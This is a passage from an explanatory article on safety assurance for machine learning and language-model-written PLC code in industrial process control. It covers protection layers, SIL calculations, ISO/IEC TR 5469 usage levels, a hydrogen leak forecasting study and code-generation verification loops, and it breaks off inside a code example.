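# Safety assurance for machine learning in industrial automation and process control

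## How an industrial plant is controlled and protected

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water plants run under automatic control. Instruments measure the process, computers compare the measurements with targets, and valves and motors carry out the corrections. Engineers used to write every rule in those computers. Some plants now also run controllers that use machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers have also begun to use language models to write controller programs and advise plant operators. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that someone else can check, that such equipment keeps the risk of injury and pollution tolerably low. For control electronics in general, this discipline is called functional safety, and its rules predate the current wave of AI.

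Those rules are easiest to understand when applied to one piece of equipment, such as a closed steel vessel into which a pump feeds a liquid hydrocarbon. If more liquid enters than leaves, the pressure rises until the steel splits, the liquid flashes into vapour and a spark ignites the vapour. Vessels of this kind are the profession's standard example. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main standards on the subject, uses one in its guidance, and *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) works through a full risk calculation for another.

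### Sensor, controller, valve

Suppose the vessel runs at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure, and is designed for 16 bar. A sensor turns the pressure into an electrical signal and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and sets outputs. One of those outputs positions a valve on a pipe that lets gas out of the top of the vessel, and opening the valve further lowers the pressure.

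A PLC works in repeated cycles called scans, typically many per second. In each scan it copies the sensor readings into memory, runs its whole program on that copy, and then updates the outputs. A reading that changes while the program is running therefore has no effect until the next scan. Anything that must carry over between scans, such as a timer or whether the pump was already on, has to be kept in a stored variable. A watchdog, which is a separate timer that the program must keep resetting, protects against a program that hangs. If the resets stop, the watchdog switches the outputs off.

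The program for the vessel is short. On every scan it subtracts the 10 bar target from the measured pressure, and the larger the difference, the further it opens the valve. It also corrects for how long the error has lasted and often for how fast it is changing. This is PID control (proportional, integral, derivative), and most control loops in industry use some form of it. A large plant has hundreds of these loops. Together with their sensors, valves and operator screens, they form the basic control system, which keeps the process at its targets during normal operation.

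Keeping a vessel's pressure at its setpoint usually keeps the vessel safe too. But if the pressure sensor sticks at 9 bar, below the setpoint, a controller working as programmed closes the outlet valve to raise the pressure. It holds the valve closed while the real pressure passes 11, 12 and then 13 bar, causing the overpressure it normally prevents.

### The layers behind the controller

An alarm sounds at 12 bar, giving the operator a few minutes to stop the pump if they believe the alarm. The alarm needs its own sensor, because an alarm connected to the stuck sensor would not sound.

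The safety instrumented system's only action on this vessel is to shut the feed when the pressure reaches 14 bar. It has a separate sensor, separate logic (usually a PLC designed for safety work) and a separate valve on the feed pipe. An action that reduces one specific risk is called a safety function, and an event that requires that action is called a demand. Shutting the feed puts the vessel in a safe state, a condition in which the hazard cannot develop. A spring closes the feed valve whenever the electrical signal is lost, so a cut cable or a power failure also shuts the feed. The system must then hold the safe state until someone resets it. Operators normally also have an emergency button that works without the logic.

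If all of that fails, a relief valve opens at 16 bar. The pressure itself lifts a spring-loaded disc, and the contents escape to a flare, where they burn under control. This type of valve contains no electronics or software.

Each of these safeguards is a protection layer, which IEC defines as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". Layers further out, such as water sprays, fire crews and evacuation plans, limit the harm but do not save the vessel. Some processes are harder to make safe than this one. A reactor that keeps producing heat after its feed stops is safe only while something cools it, so shutting it off is not enough.

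Two IEC standards cover safety instrumented systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, and companies that make pressure sensors or safety PLCs follow it. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants and is for the people who design, assemble and use the whole system. Anyone can read its first edition, from 2003, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), an identical national adoption. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) replaced that edition, adding requirements on the management of change and on security, and expanding those on the control system as a protection layer. A third edition of IEC 61508 is in preparation. Belliardi (2026), who is secretary of an IEC committee but was speaking for himself, said in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* that AI in manufacturing still has to meet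 the current functional safety standards.

### Why the layers are separate

Separate equipment reduces the chance that all the protection fails at once. Suppose the relief valve fails to open once in 100 demands and the 14 bar trip also fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. In a real plant, they may well share a cause, which engineers call common cause failure. For example, a sticky product that plugs the inlet of the relief valve can also plug the sensor's connection. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American committee for these standards since 1994, points out that even two sensors on separate connections can plug at the same time, because the same fluid reaches both.

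When control and protection share a device, a single fault can cause an emergency and disable the response to it. If the trip used the control system's pressure sensor, for example, a sensor stuck at 9 bar would do both. IEC 61511 prohibits such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. It also requires that a control system not built to the standard be independent enough not to compromise the safety functions.

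There are also practical reasons to keep the safety system separate from the control system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, notes that engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system. With separate equipment, they can retune a control loop without reopening the safety case for the trip. Separation also makes the safety system easier to test and harder to reach for an intruder in the control system, and it reduces the analysis needed to show that the two systems don't interfere.

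Plants separate their control and safety systems to different degrees. In the oldest arrangement, the two systems share nothing and often come from different suppliers. Progressively more integrated designs use a simple data link between them, then a common network, then a common engineering workstation from which the same person can program both. The most integrated design runs control and safety code on a single controller. In 2017 the association described integrated systems on a common network as increasingly prevalent and single-controller designs as still few. Its guidance accepts that suppliers can achieve independence within shared hardware by using diverse processors and protected communications, but demonstrating that independence takes more work, and the cyber risk rises with each step toward integration.

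Many control systems have a hot standby, a spare controller that takes over when the main one fails. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because the standby shares the main controller's backplane and firmware, and takes over only if the system detects the failure. Under a note in the current IEC 61511, the standby does not count as independent. Marszal advises owners whose supplier has sold them a "redundant" control system that it is not redundant.

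### Random and systematic failure

Parts wear out, as when a valve stem corrodes or a circuit cracks. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but a large population of similar parts fails at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can quantify these random failures.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or training, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose the programmer of the trip typed 41 bar instead of 14. The trip will fail on every demand, and replacing the PLC with an identical one running the same program would not correct the error. According to the standard, the rate of such failures usually can't be estimated statistically, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. The standard therefore prescribes written requirements, independent review, testing against the requirements and control over later changes, and accepts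 these as evidence in place of a failure rate.

Machine learning failures mostly count as systematic, since replacing a part will not fix a trained network that misjudges a certain combination of temperature and pressure. But they do not fit the category neatly. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), a national printing of the international guidance on AI in safety functions, explains that the known defences against systematic failure start from a specification, whereas a learned component's behaviour comes largely from data. Belliardi adds that the outputs of some AI systems can change even when the inputs are the same, so an incident may not be reproducible. Under the classical definition of systematic failure, recreating the cause recreates the failure.

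### Putting a number on the trip

The main measure for random failures is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that a safety function does not work when it is needed. The trip on the vessel may not be triggered for years, so if its valve seizes, nobody notices until the pressure reaches 14 bar or a technician carries out a proof test, a deliberate check for hidden faults.

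Let λ be the rate at which the trip develops dangerous faults that stay hidden, and T the time between proof tests. Just after a test the trip is known to work. At a time t later, the chance that a hidden fault has appeared is about λt, as long as λt is small. The chance thus climbs in a straight line from zero to λT, drops back to zero at the next test, and climbs again, like the teeth of a saw. A demand can come at any moment, so what counts is the average height of the line, which is half its peak:

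PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT / 2

If a trip has an average of one hidden dangerous fault per million hours and is tested yearly (every 8,760 hours), its PFD is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. It would fail on roughly one demand in 230. The formula assumes that the test finds every fault and that repair is quick. The rate λ combines faults in the sensor, logic and valve, and in many trips the valve contributes most of it.

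IEC groups such figures into four bands of required reliability called safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. The bands are given as probabilities of failure for functions that are called on about once a year or less. They are given in failures per hour for a function in constant use, where a dangerous fault leads to harm unless something else prevents it.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, constant use |
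|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 to 10 in a million |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 to 10 in 10 million |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 to 10 in 100 million |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 to 10 in a billion |

At 0.0044, the trip falls in the SIL 2 band. To qualify as SIL 2, the design must also meet the requirements against systematic failure and, for many components, include a spare channel. SIL 4 functions are rare in process plants, and the 2003 edition advises designers to change the process or add layers before resorting to one.

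The effect of common cause failure on these numbers is easy to underestimate. If the owner installs a second complete trip next to the first, either can shut the feed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the formula for such a pair, with one term for two separate faults that coincide and another for faults that affect both channels at once. If a tenth of all hidden faults are shared, then with the figures above, coincidence contributes about 0.00002 and shared causes about 0.00044. The second trip therefore reduces the probability of failure by a little less than tenfold, compared with about 170-fold if the two trips were fully independent.

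### The calculation for the vessel

Analysts usually use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether these protections are enough. They estimate how often one cause of one accident occurs, then multiply that frequency by the failure probability of each independent layer.

For the vessel, let a control failure push the pressure towards danger once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Let the relief valve fail on one demand in 100. With those two figures alone the vessel would rupture 0.001 times a year, once in a thousand years. Suppose the company tolerates 10 in a million per year for an event of this severity. It is short by a factor of 100, and the trip has to make up the difference:

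0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.0000044 per year

That is 4.4 in a million, a bit under half the target, but the margin is thin. If the plant lets the interval between proof tests slip from one year to three, the trip's PFD rises to 0.013, which drops it into the SIL 1 band, and the result becomes 13 in a million, above the target. The figure for the relief valve is even less certain. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists published values from 0.1 to 0.00001 and recommends 0.01 for screening, assuming sound design and maintenance. If the value were 0.1, the vessel would miss the target by a factor of more than four.

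Companies also choose the target. Beedle reports that they usually set it between 1 and 100 in a million per year for a single event, and that many pick the lowest figure through a misreading. Britain's safety regulator treats a yearly death risk of one in a million as broadly acceptable, but that figure covers all the risks to one worker combined, whereas a LOPA deals with a single event. Beedle's own vessel calculation uses a target of one in a million and two causes, a control failure (0.1 per year) and an operator error at start-up (0.2 per year). The trip then needs a PFD of 0.0083, which is just inside SIL 2. With a target of ten in a million, SIL 1 would be enough, so the extra hardware is due entirely to the choice of target.

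### What an ordinary control system may claim

The 0.1 per year in these calculations comes mostly from a rule rather than from measurement. Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 forbids assuming that an ordinary control system, as the cause of an accident, fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times per hour. That is about once in eleven years, which most companies round to once in ten. The rule was in the 2003 edition, and Kenexis quotes the same limit from the current edition.

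The control system may also serve as a protection layer, for example through a second loop on the vessel that opens a vent at 13 bar. The risk reduction claimed for such a layer may not exceed 10, which means a PFD no lower than 0.1. The current wording allows a factor of exactly 10, which the 2003 wording did not. The analyst may count the same control system at most twice in one accident sequence, either as the cause and one protection layer or as two protection layers. According to Marszal, detailed fault analysis supports this cap. Two layers that share only the central processor can together reach a risk reduction of 100, but the shared processor keeps them from reaching 1,000. The calculation for the vessel above includes no risk reduction from the operator alarm or a second loop, so it stays well within the cap.

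Practitioners complain that the assumed failure rate is too high. Beedle observes that it would mean a dangerous failure every couple of weeks in a complex with 200 control loops, which is not what plants experience, and Marszal calls it "really pessimistic". Both still defend its use. The SIL 1 band for a function in constant use starts at exactly 0.00001 failures per hour, so anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming a SIL 1 controller and has to design, test and document it as one. Marszal also defends the rate because plants often change their control loops without formal review, and an operator can switch a loop to manual and leave it there.

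A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training rather than an engineer's rules, can therefore be used in a hazardous plant without any SIL. The safety case assumes a mediocre controller and backs it up with a separate trip and a relief valve. If a neural network replaces the PID loop on the vessel, the calculation stays the same, as long as the trip is unchanged and nothing is claimed for the network beyond the two limits.

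The clause limits how good a plant may assume its controller to be, but it doesn't show that a particular controller is that good. Long experience suggests that PID loops are better than the limit by a comfortable margin, but that experience doesn't extend to learned controllers. If a learned controller drove the pressure to 14 bar three times as often, the vessel's figure would rise from 4.4 to 13 in a million, with the trip and the relief valve unchanged. IEC 61511 requires the hazard assessment to record the demand rates it assumes, so an engineer who installs a learned controller has a written figure to test it against.

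### Where machine learning can enter

The international guidance distinguishes three places for AI, and later divides them into finer usage levels. The three places look quite different on the vessel.

Machine learning can be part of the safety function. For example, a network might estimate the pressure from other measurements and trip the feed. The figure of 0.0044 would then cover the electronics and the valve but not the most likely fault, which is a wrong estimate under conditions missing from the training data.

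A machine learning component can also control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, as when a neural network replaces a PID loop. The existing evidence for the safety function still applies, and the open questions are how often the controller will trigger it and whether the two are independent.

The last place machine learning can be used is at the engineer's desk. If a language model drafts the program for the safety PLC, the running plant contains no machine learning. But if the draft has "less than" where it should have "greater than", and the reviewers miss it, the vessel's trip has a systematic failure of the same kind as the 41 typed for 14.

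## The international guidance on AI in safety functions

The division into three places comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, which IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted it unchanged. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but does not bind them. It addressed a gap in the established functional safety standards, which did not cover AI and in some cases prohibited it.

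### Why trained models fit the software rules badly

IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, assumes that someone first writes down what the program must do. For the trip on the pressure vessel, a requirement might read "close the feed valve within two seconds of the pressure reaching 14 bar". A programmer turns that sentence into a few lines of code, a reviewer compares the code with the sentence, and a tester raises the pressure signal to 14 bar and times the valve. If the trip fails, an investigator can trace the failure back through the same steps.

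Now suppose the owner wants a trip that does not depend on a sensor connection that can plug. The owner trains a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose coefficients are adjusted during training, to estimate the pressure from the vessel's temperature, the inflow and the current drawn by the pump. When the estimate reaches 14 bar, the trip closes the feed valve. Nobody wrote the rules for making this estimate. The choice of training data has taken the place of a written specification, so a reviewer has no text to compare the network's behaviour with. TR 5469 states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." If the plant's records contain no case of a blocked gas outlet, the network cannot have learned how the pressure behaves when the outlet is blocked.

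After adding the missing cases to the training data, engineers have to repeat tests that the network had already passed. The network uses the same coefficients in every situation, so new examples of a blocked outlet may also change its estimates during start-up. In ordinary safety software, engineers deal with each hazard in its own piece of logic and can test each piece separately.

The usual measure of thorough testing also stops working for neural networks. Testers of ordinary code test every requirement and check that the tests run every line and take every branch. Because the code's structure follows the requirements, an untested branch often reveals a forgotten case. A typical neural network has no branches, so a single test can run all of its code while revealing almost nothing about other inputs. Three inputs with 100 distinguishable values each already make a million combinations,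 even without considering how the readings change over time.

Belliardi's concern that the same inputs can give different outputs applies only to some AI systems. According to TR 5469, many trained models are deterministic and only seem random because nobody can foresee which small differences in the input will change the output. Attackers can exploit this sensitivity with tiny, carefully chosen changes to the input, and sensor noise or a hardware fault can sometimes have a similar effect.

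Even a well-tested model can go out of date. If a technician replaces the temperature sensor with one that reads slightly higher, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, which is called data drift. If the plant switches to a more volatile feed, the same temperature goes with a higher pressure, so the relationship the network learned no longer holds. This is called concept drift, and it can occur while every reading stays within the range of the training data.

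### Six usage levels

TR 5469 grades an AI component in two ways. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes the component's influence on a safety function. The technology class describes how far engineers can show that the component is safe. Applied to the vessel, the usage levels look like this:

| Level | Role of the AI component | Example at the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network estimates the pressure and trips the feed |
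| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network in the safety system reports that the feed valve is starting to stick |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that makes automated decisions | A language model drafts the trip program |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A language model suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A neural network replaces the PID loop |
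| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model forecasts energy costs from a copy of the plant data |

The boundaries between grades are not sharp. If the owner tests the valve less often because of the A2 diagnosis, a missed fault leaves the trip broken for longer. TR 5469 allows the grade to change when a diagnosis is critical in this way. The definitions of B1 and B2 are terse, and IEC 61508 has separate rules for engineering tools that can introduce errors.

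The boundary between C and D matters most for control systems. As an example of level C, TR 5469 gives a technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". A neural network that replaces the PID loop clearly fits this description, since a poor one would drive the pressure to 14 bar more often. Separate hardware for the trip is therefore not enough to put the network at level D. The owner would also have to show that the network cannot change how often the trip has to act.

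### What the technology classes allow

A component belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under the existing functional safety standards. A simple formula for the pressure could qualify even if its coefficients came from data, provided an engineer had checked them against the physics. For a Class II component, the existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can find additional methods to cover the rest. A component belongs to Class III if engineers cannot find such methods. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I while the network itself is in Class II or III.

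TR 5469 combines the two gradings in one table, which it presents as an example. Five of its six rows have the same entries, so it fits into two:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing risk reduction concepts | An appropriate set of requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 | No |
| D | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts | Possible |

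The Class III entry means that a developer who puts such a component in a trip has no recognised way to convince an assessor that the risk is low enough. It is not a ban, which a technical report could not impose. A later clause mentions statistical evidence as part of the justification for Class III components, but does not specify how much would be enough.

One option is to redesign the system so that a conventional function handles the hazard and the AI component drops to level C. For Class III, however, the entry at level C is the same as at A1. This seems to conflict with IEC 61511, which lets a plant use any controller as long as the plant assumes the controller will fail dangerously about once in ten years and protects against that failure. The two documents are compatible if the Class III entry is read as a warning about that assumption, because there is no accepted method for showing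 that a poorly understood controller will fail so rarely.

The table also doesn't show how the evidence needed differs between levels. A mistake at A1 can disable the trip, whereas a mistake at C may only cause the trip to act more often, so the two should need different amounts of evidence. That difference has to come from the "appropriate set of requirements", which TR 5469 leaves developers to work out. Both of its worked examples are at level A1.

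The restriction on learning exists because test results apply only to the version that engineers tested, and a model that keeps learning moves away from that version. A learning controller may also try unfamiliar actions to learn their effects, which is dangerous while it is connected to a hazardous process. A network that replaced the vessel's PID loop would be at level C because of its effect on the demand rate, so it would fall outside the scheme if it kept adjusting itself. The owner would have to retrain it offline and validate the new version before installing it.

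### From data to acceptance criteria

TR 5469 offers a procedure for models that engineers cannot fully specify, based on three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and producing outputs. For each stage, developers decide which properties the system needs, such as robustness to noise. They break each property into specific questions, choose methods for answering them, and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. The criteria form part of the argument that the remaining risk is tolerable by the same standard as for other equipment.

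For the pressure estimator, the developers would start their work on data from the hazard analysis, which lists the ways the pressure can rise. They would check that the data cover each of these, from a blocked outlet to a fire outside the vessel, in all its reasonable variations, for example with the vessel nearly empty and nearly full. They would also check that the examples are numerous and diverse enough, and that the estimate stays stable when the readings vary slightly. During training they would keep the test data separate, perhaps by giving them to another team. For the output stage they might require the system to trip the feed whenever the readings fall outside the range covered in training.

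TR 5469 applies the procedure to a driverless truck that moves materials around a warehouse. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional software turns the distances into a three-dimensional scene, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. This protective stop is the truck's only safety function that uses machine learning, and TR 5469 assumes it is independent of the others. The network is at level A1 because the stop depends directly on its estimates, and in Class II because additional methods are available. The acceptance criteria include accuracy measures for pixels, images and sequences of images, independent review of the results, and a rule set in advance for when testing is complete.

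The example is an illustration, not a certified product, and includes no accuracy thresholds or SIL claim. TR 5469 mentions one certified element, TensorRT, Nvidia's software for converting a trained network into a form that runs efficiently. Certification of such software can support the claim that the computer runs the network correctly, but it does not show that the network will detect a person in front of the truck.

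The lack of thresholds is a serious gap, because a SIL requires a probability. Suppose a network handles n independent demands without a failure. The highest failure probability p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The developers need about 300 demands without a failure to show that p is below 0.01, the upper limit of the SIL 2 band, and about 3,000 for SIL 3. TR 5469 adds the condition that the test data must resemble what the system will meet in operation. The demands must also be independent, so a thousand readings from one slow rise in pressure count as roughly one trial. Few plants have records of 300 real overpressure events, and developers who fill the gap with simulations must show that the simulations are realistic.

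### Which software techniques still work

IEC 61508-3 lists dozens of techniques for keeping mistakes out of software. Annex A of TR 5469 goes through them and often distinguishes the trained model from the parts of an AI system that are the same in every application, such as mathematical libraries.

| Technique | Libraries and similar software | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing from the outside, without looking at the code | Applicable | Applicable |
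| Version control and repeat testing after changes | Applicable | Applicable |
| Guaranteed maximum cycle time | Applicable | Applicable |
| Tracing safety requirements into the software | Applicable | Sometimes difficult |
| Coding standards and restricted programming languages | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Running every line and branch in tests | Applicable | Possible, but less informative |
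| Formal proof | For portions of the code | Hardly possible for the whole |

A note in the annex limits its scope to Class I elements. The many entries marked as applicable are weak support for a deep neural network, because it is more likely to be in Class II or III.

Broad requirements are difficult to trace. "Detect all pedestrians" leaves open whether a person in a wheelchair counts, and nobody can list every such case. The annex contrasts this with standards for safety sensors that break detection down into measurable steps, such as requiring a certain number of measurement points to return a value within a given tolerance. An engineer can trace and test that requirement whether or not a neural network produces the values. By the same logic, "estimate the pressure to within 0.3 bar" is a much better task for a network than "recognise a dangerous situation".

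Other techniques still apply, but in a different form. A limit on the size of a software module becomes a limit on the number of layers or connections in a network. Fault detection has to include checking whether the inputs have moved away from the training data. A second, different program can still monitor the first, but two networks trained on the same data may well fail on the same inputs. This is another example of common cause failure, and the annex recommends using different data as well as different software. It also calls for developers to plan for changes to the model from the start, including what would trigger a change and how engineers would respond.

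### A hydrogen forecast for ship operators

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) applied the usage levels to their own system, meant for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. On these ships, gas can leak into the enclosed space around the tank connections. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4 to 75%. When the sensors detect 4%, a conventional emergency shutdown system closes the valves and stops the pumps. A shutdown is costly and disruptive, so the researchers want to warn operators early enough to avoid one. Conventional simulations of the gas take hours, which is too long for a leak that develops in seconds.

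The system starts when any sensor reads more than 0.9% hydrogen. For ten seconds, seven small neural networks use readings from 29 sensors to estimate how fast the gas is leaking. The system averages their estimates and treats disagreement between them as a sign of unreliability. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of likely values with each prediction, then forecasts the concentration throughout the space, including places without sensors. If the forecast approaches 4%, the display shows recommended measures, such as slower fuelling or more ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them.

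The design also includes an input guard, which checks for missing or frozen readings, and a monitor that flags conditions unlike the training data. Neither has an implementation yet.

No public data existed for a ship's tank space, so the researchers used 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. Six of the simulations reproduced experiments, so there were 26 distinct cases. On the test data, the networks' estimate of the leak rate was off by an average of 0.052 grams per second, for leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second. The Gaussian process's predictions differed from the measured concentration by an average of 1.8 percentage points when it used the true leak rate and 2.5 points when it used the estimated rate.

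Flehmig and colleagues compare the 1.8 points with the sensors' accuracy of 1 point and conclude that the forecast is close to the limit of what the instruments can measure. The forecast looks less accurate when compared with the 4% shutdown threshold, since 2.5 points is about 60% of that value. The concentrations in the test data averaged 10%, so errors near the threshold may be smaller, but the study does not report them separately.

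One version of the model gave narrow ranges around each forecast that often missed the true value when the leak was large. The researchers chose another version, whose 95% ranges contained 99% of the measurements when it received the true leak rate. It is better for such a system to be too cautious than too confident, but its ranges averaged almost 13 percentage points wide, which may not help an operator much when the decision depends on 4%.

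The system performs worst on the most dangerous leaks. The training data contain few leaks above 0.8 grams per second, and the networks severely underestimated the rate of leaks above 1 gram per second, which causes the Gaussian process to forecast too little hydrogen. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on the warning flags and, ultimately, on the independent shutdown.

They placed the system at level D, based on their interpretation of TR 5469. They ruled out using it inside the safety function because, they write, data-driven models cannot reach the low failure rates that safety functions need. The formula for failure-free demands supports this. The final test used four experiments, and even a perfect result on four independent leaks would show only that the system fails on fewer than 53% of leaks, at 95% confidence. Level D requires no such evidence, because existing risk reduction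 concepts are enough for any technology class.

### Level C or level D?

There is a reasonable case for Usage Level D because the shutdown system has its own logic and valves, and the forecasting system receives only a copy of the sensor readings, so a wrong forecast cannot stop the valves from closing at 4%. TR 5469 also discusses simulators that show a human supervisor the likely outcomes of a decision, and places them at "Usage Level C or D".

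But the system is meant to reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, which means changing the demand rate, the effect that TR 5469 uses to illustrate level C. The system could also raise the demand rate. An operator who sees a low forecast during a large leak may leave the ventilation off, and the gas may reach 4% when it otherwise would not have. Operators can also start the shutdown by hand, so a low forecast could delay someone who would have pressed the button early.

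Flehmig and colleagues reply that operators should act cautiously when the uncertainty is high, and that the system adds no risk because the shutdown remains in place. But as with the pressure vessel, an unchanged shutdown will fail more often if it is called on more often. If misleading forecasts doubled the number of leaks that reach 4%, uncontrolled releases would also double.

The study tested only forecasts, so how operators would respond is unknown. TR 5469 warns that human supervision can add risk. In its example, a driver does not notice black ice, cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

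Level C fits better. It would apply even if the system could only make operators more careful, because TR 5469 also puts techniques that clearly provide additional risk reduction at that level. Reclassifying the system would not rule it out, and its models already learn only before deployment. But the developers would have to assign a technology class and, for Class II, set requirements to match. Obvious candidates are more data on large leaks, a working monitor and trials with operators. The hazard analysis would also have to consider a higher demand rate.

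### The standards in preparation

TR 5469 cannot settle this disagreement because it offers its classification only as an example. An older technical report, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5, 2021), cannot settle it either. It explains how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, but it excludes safety systems that contain AI, such as safety sensors.

The successor to TR 5469 will be ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. It keeps TR 5469's division into three places. According to DIN, the German standards institute, engineers are to use the requirements together with the existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series also considers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

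ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024, and two years later Belliardi listed all three parts as still in preparation. The third part had reached the committee draft, an early stage of the process, and the comment period on that draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Belliardi nevertheless considers functional safety ahead of cybersecurity, where he sees a more urgent need for standards on AI in manufacturing.

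The third edition of IEC 61508 is much closer to publication. According to IEC, the final draft of the software part was registered on 1 June 2026, and voting on the general requirements closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new software part adds requirements for repeating tests after changes, which would matter for any model that needs retraining. IEC also lists a separate annex on "data driven systems" among the changes. In the 2010 edition, that phrase refers to conventional programs that engineers configure with data, such as a table of alarm limits, so the annex may not cover trained models. The 2010 edition also has an entry on using AI to correct faults, and TR 5469 reports that the committee is reviewing that entry in line with the work on AI.

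## Controller programs written by language models

If a language model makes a mistake in the program for the vessel's trip, the mistake stays in the plant as a systematic failure. The safety of using models this way therefore depends on how often they make mistakes in controller code and how many of those mistakes engineers catch before installing the program.

### Structured Text

IEC 61131-3, the standard for PLC programming languages, defines several notations. The most common in North America and Japan is the ladder diagram, which looks like the wiring of a relay circuit. Language models work with text, so most research uses Structured Text, which resembles the older programming language Pascal. In Structured Text, the vessel's trip could look like this:

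```
IF Pressure >= 14.0 THEN
    FeedValve := FALSE;
ELSIF Reset THEN
    FeedValve := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

The sign := stores a value in a variable. Setting FeedValve to FALSE removes the electrical signal from the feed valve, and the spring closes it. Even if the pressure later drops below 14 bar, FeedValve stays FALSE and the valve stays closed until someone presses the reset button.

Within a scan, the PLC runs these lines from top to bottom, and the lines below a changed value use the new value immediately. Timers are function blocks, which are ready-made pieces of code with their own memory. To make the trip ignore very short pressure spikes, an engineer would add an on-delay timer, whose output turns on only after its input has been on for a set time.

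### Draft, compile, repair, test

The simplest method is to give a language model the requirement and use its first answer. Since 2024, researchers have mostly had the model revise its program using feedback from ordinary engineering software. A compiler lists any errors for the model to repair. Other tools then check how the program behaves and send their findings back to the model.

Two systems from 2024 set this pattern. LLM4PLC combined a compiler, formal verification (a mathematical check of the program) and guidance from an engineer. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) reports that LLM4PLC raised the success rate on a manufacturing test rig from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC automated the whole process by assigning planning, coding, debugging and verification to separate agents. With GPT-4o, it produced programs that passed verification on 68% of 16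 easy tasks and 42.3% of seven medium ones.

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter loop from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and its robotics company KUKA. The software first collects the variable names and function blocks that a project already uses, so the model can write code that fits them. The model then reviews its draft against a checklist that includes, for example, whether an alarm could leave a valve or motor in a hazardous state. After compiling the project, the loop runs a test copy, forces its inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with the requirement.

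The model's output alone cannot establish that a check has passed, because the loop compares each claim with the tool's own log. Any edit to the program cancels all earlier passes. The loop allows two repairs per check and reports the task as incomplete if the check still fails.

One task, from a coking refinery, required a flow target of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. SemaPLC's draft compiled but used a single value for both cases, so it produced 2,500 when the loop forced a low flow. The model then repaired the line that selects the value, and both cases passed when the tests ran again.

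Tu and colleagues measured how much each check contributed on 65 such tasks, using one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The score is the average agreement between the program's outputs and those of a hidden correct program. Programs that don't run score zero.

| Checks in the loop | Programs that compiled | Output score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 |
| Checklist review | 70.8% | 30.3 |
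| Checklist review and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 |
| Checklist review, compiler and test runs | 84.6% | 54.1 |

Test runs barely changed the share of programs that compiled, but they raised the score by 10 points. Even with all the checks, about a quarter of the outputs compared had wrong values, mostly in scenarios where a measurement went beyond its limits. The score also leaves out alarm and fault outputs, so it barely measures the parts of a program that matter most for safety.

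Across seven models, SemaPLC averaged 52.2, compared with 31.4 for the best of three earlier systems. The advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest model, GPT-5.5, which scored 65.4 in SemaPLC and 63.6 in Agents4PLC. The researchers did not repeat the runs, so this small difference may be due to chance.

### Proving that two valves never open together

A test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Model checking covers every possible sequence of inputs, but only for a property that someone has written down. Suppose a tank has a fill valve and a drain valve that must never be open together, and this program controls them:

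```
IF Stop THEN
    Fill := FALSE;
    Drain := FALSE;
ELSIF FillButton AND NOT Drain THEN
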